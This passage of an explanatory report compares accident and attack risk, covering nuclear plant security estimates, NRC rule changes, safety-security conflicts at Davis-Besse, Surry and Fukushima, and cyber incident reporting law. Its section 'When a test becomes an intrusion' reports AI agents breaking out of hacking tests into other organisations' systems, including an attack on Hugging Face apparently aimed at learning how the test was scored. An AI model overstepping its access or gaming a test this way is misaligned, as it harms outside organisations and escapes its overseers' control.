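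The other two terms are also uncertain, but analysts can study them by modeling the spread of radioactive material and testing the guards. They have little more than a few past cases from which to estimate the chance of an attack.

The formula also treats the three terms as independent, but they may not be, because attackers can respond to a plant's security. If attackers prefer badly guarded plants, hiring more guards lowers the chance of an attack as well as the chance that it succeeds, and may send the attackers to another plant. An estimate of P(attack) could therefore become wrong as soon as an operator acts on it. By contrast, buying a second diesel generator does not make the first more likely to fail.

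Analysts can avoid the problem by setting P(attack) to 1 and calculating the expected harm if an attack happens. With the original defences, that is 0.1 × $100 billion, or $10 billion per attack. This is good enough for comparing two fences at the same plant. It does not help a manager choose between a fence and a more reliable generator, because only the generator's figure accounts for how rarely the plant will need it.

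### Whether to estimate the chance of an attack

In 1986 the NRC said it had no basis for estimating the risk of an attack, and there is a good case for still not attempting an estimate. Any figure would rest largely on opinion, but once it was used in a calculation it could look as reliable as a pump's failure rate. A low figure might also persuade a plant's operators to cut the defences that had been keeping attackers away.

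The argument for estimating the likelihood of an attack is that governments already judge it without writing it down. A state that requires a plant to defeat a small armed group but not a large one has presumably decided, among other things, that the large group is much less likely to attack. The 2023 IAEA report comes close to saying this when it states that the design basis threat is the basis for judging what residual risk is acceptable. If officials never state how likely they think an attack is, nobody can check their reasoning or notice when it is out of date.

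The same report says that elements of probabilistic assessment are becoming useful in security and calls for more work on them. An analyst could use these methods without estimating P(attack), for example to calculate how likely an alarm is to detect an intruder or how long a door would hold. Both are much easier to test than P(attack).

The sceptics seem right that nobody can produce a precise figure. But regulators still have to think about likelihood, because they have to decide how much security to buy. One way to do so is to ask how likely an attack would have to be for a measure to pay for itself. In the example above, the better defences save $5 billion per attack on average and cost $2 million a year, so they are worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 1 in 2,500 a year. Across a hundred similar plants, that is one attack every 25 years on average. Experts may still disagree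 about whether attacks are that common, but they only need to agree on whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

### Testing the principle of equal risk

To apply the IAEA safety group's principle that acceptable risk is "presumptively the same" for accidents and attacks, a regulator could take the American benchmark for core damage and impose it on attacks:

$$P(\text{attack}) \times (1 - P(\text{defence works})) \le 0.0001 \text{ per year}$$

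To meet a limit of one successful attack every ten thousand years, a plant that is attacked once a century on average must stop 99% of attacks. A plant attacked once every thousand years must stop 90%, and one attacked once every ten thousand years needs no defences. Applying this limit could therefore justify very strong defences or none at all, depending on how often attacks occur, which the regulator does not know.

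So the principle does not work as a numerical limit while only accident risk has a number. The group does not present it as one and gives no figure. The word "presumptively" also allows a regulator to depart from equality for a good reason.

In a weaker but workable version, a regulator sets the same limit on the radiation that may reach the public from a design basis accident and from an attack within the design basis threat. It can enforce this limit without knowing how often either will happen, because the limit concerns only the harm. But this protects the public equally only against the events that the plant has planned for. Attacks stronger than the design basis threat might be far more or far less common than accidents worse than the design basis accident, and the regulator could not tell which from the shared limit.

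The difficulty of measuring attacks is a reason for using a different method, but not for treating the risk as small.

### American security rules since 2025

The United States is now rewriting its reactor security rules, and much of the argument is about which attacks are likely enough to plan for. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to revise its security requirements to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". Calling a risk credible is a judgment about its probability, but the order gives no number. Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)* gives the deadlines as nine months to propose revised rules and 18 months to finalise them.

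In February 2026 the NRC cited the order as one reason for dropping three planned rules on the security of spent fuel and of a deep underground repository, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026). It had proposed one of the rules in 2007.

In March the NRC approved Part 53, an optional route for licensing new reactors. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that probabilistic risk assessment mostly plays a supporting role under the older rules but is central under Part 53, including in security planning. This can be consistent with the 1986 position, because an applicant could use the assessment to show how much radioactive material an attack would release without estimating how often attacks will happen.

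In April the commissioners decided to phase out NRC-led mock attacks by 2028. Plant owners will then run the exercises while the NRC observes, the American Nuclear Society reports. The NRC's staff had recommended two exercises and an option for owners to take a larger part in designing the scenarios, but the commissioners chose a single exercise run by the owner. Each company will therefore run the main test of P(defence works) for its own site. It knows the site best but also has an interest in passing, so the test's reliability will depend heavily on how closely the NRC watches.

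The largest change is a proposed rule that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published on 26 June. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would replace some detailed instructions with "performance-based, risk-informed criteria", which set the result a plant must achieve and give it more freedom in how to achieve it. The rule covers physical security, cybersecurity, site access, spent fuel storage, drug testing and worker fatigue. The NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with nearly all of the savings going to the industry.

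The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, defends the proposal by saying that the existing rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past". The Union of Concerned Scientists counters in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the proposal would let plant owners "dramatically weaken" their protection against terrorists. Edwin Lyman, who directs the group's nuclear power safety work, thinks the NRC has forgotten what it learned from the attacks of 2001, judging by the title of his *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026).

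The NRC's summary of costs and benefits gives a dollar figure for the rule's savings but not for any change in the risk of attack. At the higher discount rate, the savings come to about $45 million a year. By a rough calculation, if a successful attack would cost $100 billion, the rule is worth having only if it raises the yearly chance of one, across all the sites it covers, by less than about 1 in 2,200. Some of the savings come from changes that have little to do with armed attackers, such as less frequent random drug tests for most workers, so the threshold for the physical security changes alone would be lower. Evidently the NRC believes that the increase is below the threshold, or zero, and its critics believe that it is above. Neither side has a record of past attacks that would settle the disagreement.

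The proposal was apparently still not final by October 2026. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC finalised a different rule that month, on reusing test data from government reactor projects, and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order.

In November the NRC also narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which drafted the first safety goals in 1980 and warned that sabotage complicated them. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee's reviews do not cover threat assessment, physical security or mock attacks. The NRC's notice groups these with matters "unrelated or merely tangential" to a plant's safety. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17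 December.

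## Nuclear plant measures that serve both purposes, and measures that conflict

Regulators estimate accident risk and attack risk by different methods, but much of the equipment at a nuclear plant protects against both. The clearest example is the containment, a building of steel and reinforced concrete around the reactor. It holds in radioactive material if the fuel melts, and it makes the reactor hard to damage from outside. A good containment can withstand a deliberate aircraft crash or debris thrown by a tornado, according to *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019) by WENRA, an association of western European nuclear regulators.

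Backup systems also serve both purposes. A safety system must normally still work after one set of its equipment fails. An attacker therefore has to disable several targets to cause a release, as the IAEA's safety group pointed out in 2010. Backups help only if the sets of equipment are far enough apart that a single fire, flood or bomb cannot destroy them all.

Fukushima showed the value of backups that differ from one another. The tsunami flooded the emergency diesel generators for Units 1, 2 and 4, but an air-cooled generator at Unit 6 survived, according to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). The plant also had a spare power line from another utility's network, but it could not feed Unit 1 because the sockets did not match.

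Controlling access to vital areas also serves both purposes. For safety, it keeps workers away from radiation and untrained people away from the pumps. For security, it keeps out intruders and makes it harder for a disloyal employee to reach both halves of a backup system. In an evacuation, the entry records also show whether everyone has left.

Some protections against human error also protect against sabotage. Passive safety systems, which rely on natural forces such as gravity and need little or no action from operators, leave fewer controls to misuse. The IAEA's safety group says only that these systems "may" be harder to tamper with, and that caution seems right because a saboteur could still block a pipe. WENRA warns that safety design will not always be enough against attackers, so plants need some measures purely for security.

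### Security measures that get in the way

Barriers are the most obvious source of conflict. A plant installs heavy doors and fences to delay attackers until the police arrive. The same obstacles can delay a fire brigade or block an evacuation route. The IAEA's safety group lists several other conflicts:

- During an attack, guards may close an area that operators need to enter, for example to open a cooling valve by hand.
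- Guards may have firing positions that put safety equipment, or the route to it, in the line of fire.
- Heavy protection around a machine can make it harder to inspect and maintain.

Safety work can weaken security as well. Electricians who cut the power to a room before a repair may also switch off its cameras. When a plant shuts down to refuel, it brings in many outside contractors for maintenance, and the guards have to check them all.

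These conflicts matter most in an emergency. An attack that damages cooling equipment also starts an accident, so guards and operators need the same corridors at the same time. The safety group therefore wants outside forces to consult the plant's operator before acting on the site. Because there may be no time to do so, it also advises planning for those situations and holding joint exercises.

If a conflict is unavoidable, the group recommends the choice with the lowest overall risk to the public. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because managers have no reliable figure for the chance of an attack.

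Better design can sometimes remove the conflict. When an electric lock loses power, it may stay shut for security or release so that people inside can get out. WENRA suggests a mechanical backup for such doors, and says that security equipment should fail in a secure state only where this does not affect nuclear safety.

### Locked doors at Davis-Besse and Surry

Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had to get through several locks during an emergency on 9 June 1985 (U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant*, 1985). Two steam generators remove heat from the plant's reactor, and they need a constant supply of water, called feedwater. Without it, they can boil dry in as little as five minutes, and the reactor then starts to heat up even though it has shut down.

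At 1:35 a.m. one of the two main feedwater pumps stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically 30 seconds later. Two steam valves then closed when they should have stayed open, which cut off the steam that drove the other main pump. An operator tried to start the emergency water supply early but pressed the wrong two buttons, which cut both steam generators off from it. His supervisor corrected the mistake about a minute later. By then both emergency pumps had shut down because their turbines were spinning too fast, and the operators could not reopen two valves from the control room.

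Operators had to restart the equipment by hand, and it was in locked compartments deep in the plant. Two of them ran down the stairs, though the company prohibited running. One threw the keys to the other, who was slightly ahead, so that he could start unlocking the padlock on the pump room's only entrance. Another operator set off for a chained and locked valve without a key to it or to the doors on the way. He had a plastic card for the card readers, but he knew these cards sometimes broke.

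The steam generators had no feedwater for nearly 12 minutes and essentially boiled dry. The operators restored the supply in time to prevent major damage or an abnormal release of radioactivity.

The locks probably caused only a small part of the delay. Operators opened both valves, which were in different rooms, in about three and a half minutes. The two men in the pump rooms spent longer than that trying to restart the pumps. Neither had done it before, and they succeeded only after a more experienced colleague arrived and used a valve wrench. Better training would probably have saved more time than removing the padlock, but the plant was still relying on a plastic card that could have broken.

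The card readers did fail at the Surry plant in Virginia in 1986, after a burst pipe that killed four workers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Pipe Rupture at Surry Nuclear Plant Kills Four Workers* reports that water entered one reader and shorted out the system for the whole plant. Locked doors trapped an operator in a stairwell behind the control room, where carbon dioxide, apparently from the fire-suppression system, made it hard for him to breathe. Guards stood at key doors to let workers through until the readers worked again about 20 minutes later. Surry is the better example of a security measure endangering staff and hindering the response to an accident.

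Plants also lock doors for safety reasons. During a test at the Limerick plant in September 1985, an operator went to open a failed cooling valve by hand and found the room locked, apparently because of the radiation inside (Lochbaum 2011, *Fission Stories #56*).

Davis-Besse had a similar conflict between two safety measures. Until January 1985, operators could start a spare electric feedwater pump with one switch in the control room. The plant then disabled the pump because its pipes ran through the emergency pump rooms and might burst there. On the night of the accident, the assistant shift supervisor had to open four valves and replace the fuses before anyone could use the pump. He did this in about four minutes, although colleagues who had walked through the procedure had needed 15 to 20.

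### A security order that might have helped at Fukushima

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to consider what would happen if an airliner hit a nuclear plant. In February 2002 it ordered every operating plant to strengthen its security. Section B.5.b of the order required plants to prepare for a fire or explosion that destroyed a large part of the site. They had to find ways to keep cooling the reactor and the used fuel, and to keep the containment working, with whatever equipment was still available.

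Nobody could predict which equipment would survive an attack, so plants acquired portable pumps and wrote instructions for running some cooling systems by hand without electricity. Although the order was about security, these preparations would also help in many accidents. A crew can use the same portable pump to get water into a reactor whether a plane or a flood destroyed the usual one.

Japan's nuclear regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), learned of the B.5.b measures from the Americans but did not pass them on to the country's utilities. When the earthquake and tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011, Units 1, 2 and 4 lost all electricity, and Unit 3 had only batteries, which later failed. Instruments and lights went out, and the staff had to improvise without suitable tools or manuals.

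Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission to investigate the accident, and it interviewed 1,167 people. The commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Its report says that regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity to the plant. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to reduce this risk. The commission concluded that the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed on the American B.5.b measures and TEPCO had adopted them.

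The word "might" is needed because the staff had very different amounts of time at the three reactors that melted down. The table uses the commission's timeline, which takes the start of core damage from TEPCO's computer analysis. Times are in hours after the tsunami.

| Reactor | Core damage began | Emergency injection of water began |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 3 | 14 |
| Unit 3 | 43 | 42 |
| Unit 2 | 76 | 76 |

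At Unit 1, a well-prepared crew would have had about three hours to bring in and connect a pump in an unlit plant full of debris. Units 2 and 3 still had some cooling for well over a day. With a pump in place and a practised procedure, their crews would have had a much better chance of injecting water before the cooling stopped. At Unit 3, the last cooling stopped nearly seven hours before the fresh water arrived.

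The American measures of 2002 also had weaknesses that would have mattered at Fukushima. The NRC did not require plants to protect the portable equipment from earthquakes and floods, or to have enough of it for several reactors at once. The tsunami disabled several reactors and washed away vehicles and heavy machinery, so TEPCO could have lost its new pump even if it had followed the American order exactly.

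The NRC dealt with both weaknesses after the accident. In March 2012 it ordered plants to prepare for the loss of power and cooling at every reactor on a site after an extreme natural event. The American industry met the order through a programme called FLEX (diverse and flexible coping strategies). A plant first relies on installed equipment such as batteries, then connects portable pumps and generators stored on the site, and finally brings in more equipment from elsewhere. The plant must give the portable equipment reasonable protection from natural hazards. In 2019 the NRC combined these requirements with those from B.5.b in one regulation, 10 CFR 50.155, which covers both natural disasters and large fires or explosions. Other countries also provided emergency equipment and trained staff to use it during the period of the IAEA's post-Fukushima action plan.

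### What the security money bought

B.5.b suggests that security spending can improve safety if it pays for ways to limit damage. A portable pump is useful after either a plane crash or a tsunami, but more guards and higher fences at Fukushima would not have reduced the damage from the tsunami. A plant's total security budget is therefore a poor guide to how much that spending improves safety.

By 2006 NISA and TEPCO also had a safety reason, apart from security, to prepare for a complete loss of power with measures such as the pumps. They did not act on it, and they may well not have acted on a warning about terrorists either. Because Japan never adopted the measures, Fukushima is evidence of a missed opportunity, but it does not prove that the measures would have worked.

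American secrecy played some part, but NISA's unwillingness to use what it knew seems to have mattered more. The NRC at first treated the details of B.5.b as sensitive, so fewer engineers could notice that a flood might do the same damage as a plane. But NISA knew those details. The NRC also put the general requirement into a public regulation in 2009, two years before the tsunami, so anyone in Japan could have read it. The chairman of the Diet's commission blamed a close-knit elite with little regard for anything "not invented here". The commission called for a new regulatory organisation, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's list of the commission's recommendations.

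Regulators could still have shared the idea more widely at little risk. A saboteur could use the location of a plant's portable pump, but would gain almost nothing from learning that plants should have one. The IAEA's advisory groups likewise wrote in their joint 2023 report that general information about how plants protect themselves does not weaken security and may deter attackers. They believed that the security field is less effective because it shares too little.

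Matthew Bunn and Olli Heinonen of Harvard argued in *Preventing the Next Fukushima* (2011) that terrorists might try to cut off a plant's power and cooling deliberately, as the tsunami had done by chance. They called for strengthening safety and security standards together. Repeated power losses at Zaporizhzhia have since made that scenario much more credible. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's newsletter, *Nuclear Non-proliferation Policy Letter No.0004* (2013), also reviewed four inquiries into the Fukushima accident for lessons about nuclear security.

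### When more guards mean less security

Security measures can also undermine security itself. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards at nuclear sites might backfire. After the 2001 attacks, many people had assumed that more guards would make these sites safer, much as more backup pumps make a reactor safer.

Adding guards to a nuclear plant raises the chance that one of them may be working for the attackers. If each guard had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to help them (an illustrative figure), the chance that at least one would help would be about 5% with 50 guards and about 10% with 100. A single traitor who knows the patrols and has the keys could defeat the whole force, much as contaminated fuel could disable every diesel generator.

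People may also work less carefully when they have colleagues to rely on. If three guards hear an alarm, each may assume that another will check it. Finally, managers who believe a site is well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid, which can cancel out the benefit of the extra guards.

In the example, doubling the force could still be worthwhile if it greatly improved the chance of defeating an outside attack, or if good vetting made traitors much rarer than 1 in 1,000. Sagan therefore did not conclude that plants should have few guards. His argument is most useful as a warning against treating extra guards like backup pumps, which may share a fault with the first pump but won't deliberately help an attacker, as a guard might.

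More guards can create safety problems too, since each may need access to the site and perhaps to carry a weapon near important equipment. So before adding guards, plant managers should check the effects on operators as well as on defences.

### Managing the overlap

Since 2009, an NRC rule, 10 CFR 73.58, has required American plants to look for such conflicts. Before making a change, a plant must assess whether it could harm safety or security. The rule covers new equipment, maintenance, access restrictions and changes to guards' duties, among other things. If the plant finds a conflict, it must tell the relevant people and compensate for it. In the earlier example of the electricians, the plant could post a guard in the room until the cameras were working again.

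The rule is a sensible precaution, but it covers only the harm that a measure might do. A plant's operator can comply without considering whether a security measure could also help in an accident. The rule would not have required anyone to notice before 2011 that pumps bought in case of a terrorist attack might be needed in a flood.

WENRA took a broader approach. In 2017 it set up a task force of safety and security experts, who reviewed regulations and past events and identified 13 areas where the two fields interact. These include computer systems, staff training, plant modifications and escape routes. The task force recommends that safety and security experts assess changes together, and that designers consider security from the start, when the layout is easier to change.

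WENRA's report also says that a plant should treat an event as "cause agnostic" until someone confirms what started it. If an explosion destroys a pump, operators should begin restoring cooling without waiting to learn whether a bomb caused it. But attackers may still be on the site, so WENRA asks plants to consider malicious activity when the cause is unclear and to include security staff in the emergency response.

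Many of the remaining difficulties involve people. Security staff often come from the police or the armed forces and are used to secrecy, while safety staff are more likely to be engineers used to openness. The IAEA's 2023 report says separate safety and security cultures were useful while security was becoming a priority, but it now recommends a more integrated culture, with each group helping to train the other. This would probably help, but safety depends on workers admitting mistakes, and after a complete merger they may be less willing to admit them to someone who is also looking for saboteurs.

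*Interfaces among Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3S)* (Sanders, Pope and colleagues, 2015) traces conflicts between safety, security and safeguards to access to information and nuclear material. Safety and security staff both want to keep people away from the material, but safeguards inspectors, who check that nobody diverts it to weapons, need to get close enough to measure it.

Countries also have to decide whether one regulator should handle both safety and security. Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States have a single regulator, according to the 2023 report, while Australia and France have two. The number of single regulators is growing. The IAEA's safety group wrote in 2010 that many countries see advantages in a single regulator, because it can more easily keep the two sets of rules compatible. Where there are two, they need a formal way to consult each other. Even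 a single regulator has to rely on other agencies for intelligence and armed support.

The history of B.5.b suggests that having one regulator for both safety and security has limited benefit, though the argument for it is reasonable. The NRC was responsible for both when it issued the order in 2002, but it took ten years and an accident in another country for the agency to require plants to protect the same kind of equipment from earthquakes and floods.

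## How cybersecurity law and institutions treat failures without an attacker

In the United States, one regulator oversees both accidents and attacks at nuclear plants. When a large computer system fails, the part of government responsible often depends on the cause. The owner may have to report a criminal break-in to a national cybersecurity agency, but if an engineer entered the wrong setting, the owner may have to report the failure to a telecoms or banking regulator instead, or to nobody.

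### Three aims that do not need an attacker

The standard aims of information security are confidentiality, integrity and availability, and an accident can compromise any of them. A clerk who emails a patient list to the wrong address breaches confidentiality, a software bug can corrupt the list, and a flood in the server room can make it unavailable.

American law keeps these aims but defines the work of achieving them more narrowly. The 2014 section of the U.S. Code on federal agencies' computers defines availability as "timely and reliable access to and use of information", but it defines information security as protection from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction". On a literal reading, an agency's loss of records to a worn-out disk is a failure of availability but not of information security.

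Technical guidance stayed broader than the statute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards for federal agencies, includes power cuts and damaged equipment among the disruptions in its contingency planning guide. Agencies therefore prepare for accidents, though the law's definition of security gives them little reason to.

### The Year 2000 problem and the turn to attackers

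In the 1990s governments worked to prevent a computer accident. Many programmers had stored years as two digits because memory was expensive. Their programs could therefore treat 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or reject a valid bank card. In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council to coordinate repairs, and that October Congress limited companies' liability for sharing information about the problem. Few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented more or the danger had been exaggerated.

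This accident was unusually easy to organise against because everyone knew the date and the same fault appeared in programs everywhere. Most accidents have no such deadline, and the council closed once the date had passed.

Policy against attackers developed in the same years and lasted longer. In May 1998 Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 on critical infrastructure, the systems a country cannot do without, such as power grids, banks and telephone networks. He acknowledged in it that these systems had become more vulnerable to equipment failure, human error and bad weather, as well as to attacks, but his goal was to protect them from "intentional acts".

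The attacks of September 2001 pushed policy further in this direction. The new Department of Homeland Security took over much of the work, which its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now leads.

### What counts as an incident

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires CISA to make companies report serious incidents. CISA's proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) defines a cyber incident as an event that actually jeopardizes a computer system, or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on it, "without lawful authority". A company would have to report an incident within 72 hours if it was substantial, for example if it stopped the company from delivering its services.

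The words "without lawful authority" tend to exclude accidents. CISA also proposes that a substantial incident should count "regardless of cause", but this means only that the attacker's method doesn't matter. The causes it lists are all hostile, such as ransomware, a tampered software supply chain or a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a website.

Congress also excluded incidents that somebody causes in good faith while doing what the system's owner asked. CISA's two examples are a contractor who causes an outage by accidentally misconfiguring a device, and an authorised penetration test (a mock attack on a computer system) that does real damage.

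CISA does not address the same mistake by a company's own employee. The company would probably not have to report it, because the employee had authority to change the system and a mistake does not remove that authority. The separate exclusion for contractors complicates this reading slightly, since Congress would hardly have needed it if good-faith mistakes always counted as lawfully authorized. Still, it would be odd to make a company report its own employees' mistakes but not its contractor's.

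The EU's NIS2 directive of December 2022, which covers many essential services and digital companies, defines an incident differently, as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or services. The definition applies regardless of who caused the event or whether they had permission.

NIS2 also requires companies to take an all-hazards approach to protecting their systems, which means preparing for disruptions from any cause. Its preamble mentions system failures, human error, malicious acts and natural phenomena. The directive defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but did not. The required measures include backups and disaster recovery, which help after any failure, as well as encryption and stronger login checks, which mainly stop intruders. They do not explicitly include testing routine changes before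 release, although the item on secure development and maintenance could cover it.

NIS2 requires a company to report an incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to others. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notice. The early warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the company suspects "unlawful or malicious acts". Under CIRCIA, by contrast, the cause helps determine whether a company has to report the incident at all.

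A separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to European banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers events "unplanned by the financial entity" that compromise the security of the firm's systems and harm its data or services. As in NIS2, "security" means a system's ability to resist any event that might compromise it, so DORA covers accidents as well as attacks.

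### One bad configuration change

Suppose an engineer at a large bank makes a typing error while changing a setting on the system that routes payments. The system rejects every transaction, and customers cannot make payments for a day. The bank finds the error within an hour but needs the rest of the day to recover. The table shows how the wording of each definition applies to this outage, regardless of which organisations each law covers.

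| Law | Words that decide the case | Does the outage count? |
|---|---|---|
| US law for federal agencies | "without lawful authority", or a violation of law or security policy | Only if the engineer broke a rule, such as skipping a required security check |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | "without lawful authority" | Probably not |
| NIS2 | "an event compromising the availability" | Yes |
| DORA | "unplanned by the financial entity" | Yes, because the bank planned the change but not the outage |

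In practice a European bank would report under DORA alone, because NIS2 gives way to sector laws whose requirements are at least equivalent.

Under CISA's proposal, whether the bank must report can depend on what caused the outage, even when the effect on customers is the same. If the engineer sabotaged the system deliberately, the bank would almost certainly have to report. If a contractor made the typing error, it would not. If the bank did not yet know the cause but reasonably believed that an intruder might be responsible, it would have to report within 72 hours, even if the cause later turned out to be a typing error. It would also have to report if it shut the system down itself to stop ransomware from spreading, because CISA treats the shutdown as a result of the attack. All of these outages would count under NIS2.

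### The American rule in late 2026

As of mid-November 2026, companies did not have to report anything under CIRCIA, because CISA had not published the final rule. The agency missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then aimed for May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). A funding gap at the department then delayed the agency's public meetings until June, when more than 1,200 people took part.

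CISA missed its September target as well. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), it sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

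The final text may be narrower, since many companies asked for lighter duties and clearer definitions. It is unlikely to cover accidents, because Congress wrote "without lawful authority" into the underlying definition and CISA cannot simply drop the words.

CISA's voluntary reporting form has a similar focus. In the version released on 9 November, CISA asks whether an incident involved malware, hacking, insider threats or social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The form also uses a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques so CISA can spot connections between incidents. A company that had broken its own payment system would have little to enter under these headings.

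The European rules may change too, because the European Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 in November 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2025) is a copy of the directive with the proposed changes marked.

### Who handles the other outages

In the United States, most rules on accidental outages come from sector regulators. Telephone companies must report large outages to the Federal Communications Commission, whatever the cause. The usual threshold is an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and adds up to at least 900,000 user-minutes, such as 30,000 customers losing service for half an hour.

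Since 2022, American banks have had a similar duty to tell their main federal regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that one has happened. The regulators define such an incident by actual harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and their examples include a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages for customers. A bank that made the typing error would probably have to tell its banking regulator but not CISA. At least for banks, the gap in American law is therefore narrower than it would be under CIRCIA alone.

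The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States one morning in January 2023 because a system that sends safety notices to pilots had failed. The FAA found that contractors had accidentally deleted files while working on a database. It had the expertise to understand the fault, but it was examining a system it ran itself.

In Europe, NIS2 now sets the security and reporting duties of telecoms companies, replacing the rules in an older telecoms law. Countries may still leave the existing telecoms regulator in charge to keep its experience, so more than one agency can apply the common definition.

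Sector regulators are less suited to a failure that crosses sectors. If a cloud computing company makes a mistake, banks, airlines and hospitals can all stop working at once. Each regulator may learn about the failure in its own sector, while nobody has the job of putting the parts together.

### Whether to keep accidents and attacks apart

A cybersecurity agency has good reasons to specialise in attackers. Tracing an intruder takes different skills from finding out why a database crashed, and it often depends on secret intelligence. Governments can also deter attackers with prosecutions and sanctions, which don't prevent accidents such as typing errors. Companies already have a strong reason to prevent accidents because they lose money when their systems fail, but they cannot arrest foreign hackers.

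CISA also wants reports so that it can identify attackers' methods and quickly warn other potential victims. Thousands of reports about botched upgrades could make it harder to find the few that describe a new method of attack. Companies might also be less open. Some companies that commented on CIRCIA urged CISA to remember that they are the victims and to cooperate with them rather than punish them. A company can less easily call itself a victim when it caused the outage.

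Separating accidents from attacks at the reporting stage is difficult because the cause may still be unknown. CISA recognises this by requiring reports when a company reasonably suspects an intruder, but the company must then judge the cause during an emergency, and its legal duty depends on that judgment. An engineer who wrongly assumes that an outage is routine could delay a warning about an attack.

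Defenders can also learn from accidents where systems are fragile. If one bad setting can stop a bank's payments for a day, an intruder who can change that setting can do the same. CISA worries about a "blind spot" in which a company suffers a serious incident but doesn't have to report it because of how it began. CISA makes this argument to explain why an attack through a supplier should be reportable, but it applies just as well to a supplier's mistake.

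The case for separate investigators is stronger than the case for separate reports. A company could send one report stating what it suspects, and the agency could pass suspected crimes to specialists and other failures to engineers. NIS2 comes close to this. Companies report to an incident response team or a designated authority, which advises them on contacting the police if it suspects a crime. Under the directive, reporting an incident does not by itself increase a company's liability, which partly answers the worry about openness. The extra reports would still take staff time, so an agency without more staff might reasonably set a higher threshold for accidents.

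### When a test becomes an intrusion

In 2026 AI developers reported several cases in which AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills that were meant to be isolated. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

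Another case that month involved OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nearly 700 of OpenAI's test agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). METR, the AI evaluation group that investigated the agents' behaviour, concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to work out how the test was scored.

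No person intended these intrusions. They were accidents for the developer, whose tests had gone beyond their limits. The affected organisation still had to respond as it would to any other break-in, by closing the way in and finding out what the intruder had taken.

CISA's proposed definition would probably cover these intrusions, because it requires a lack of lawful authority but not hostile intent. The exclusion for authorised tests should not apply, since the owner of the invaded system had not asked for a test. The intrusions also differ from a case that CISA would excuse and a developer's lawyer might cite, in which a cloud company's test of its own systems accidentally cuts off its customers. Those customers lose a service they buy from the company being tested, whereas here the software broke into somebody else's system.

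The developer might have no duty to report under CIRCIA, even though it has the best records of what happened. CISA's proposal would require the organisation that suffers the impact to report, and a supplier would not have to report merely because its failure harmed a customer. NIS2 requires companies to report incidents that significantly affect their own services, so a developer whose services kept running would probably not have to report under NIS2 either.

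Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test, as it explains in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If CIRCIA had been in force and had covered Hugging Face, the company would have had to report the attack by 19 July at the latest, when the intruder was still unknown.

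## What outage and breach records show about accidents and attacks

Legal definitions affect the statistics because they determine which incidents companies have to report. European records of telephone outages are mostly of accidents, while Australian records of personal data breaches are mostly of attacks. Both can be accurate because they count different kinds of harm. Anyone using them to compare accidents with attacks needs to know what each leaves out.

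### Outages in European telecoms

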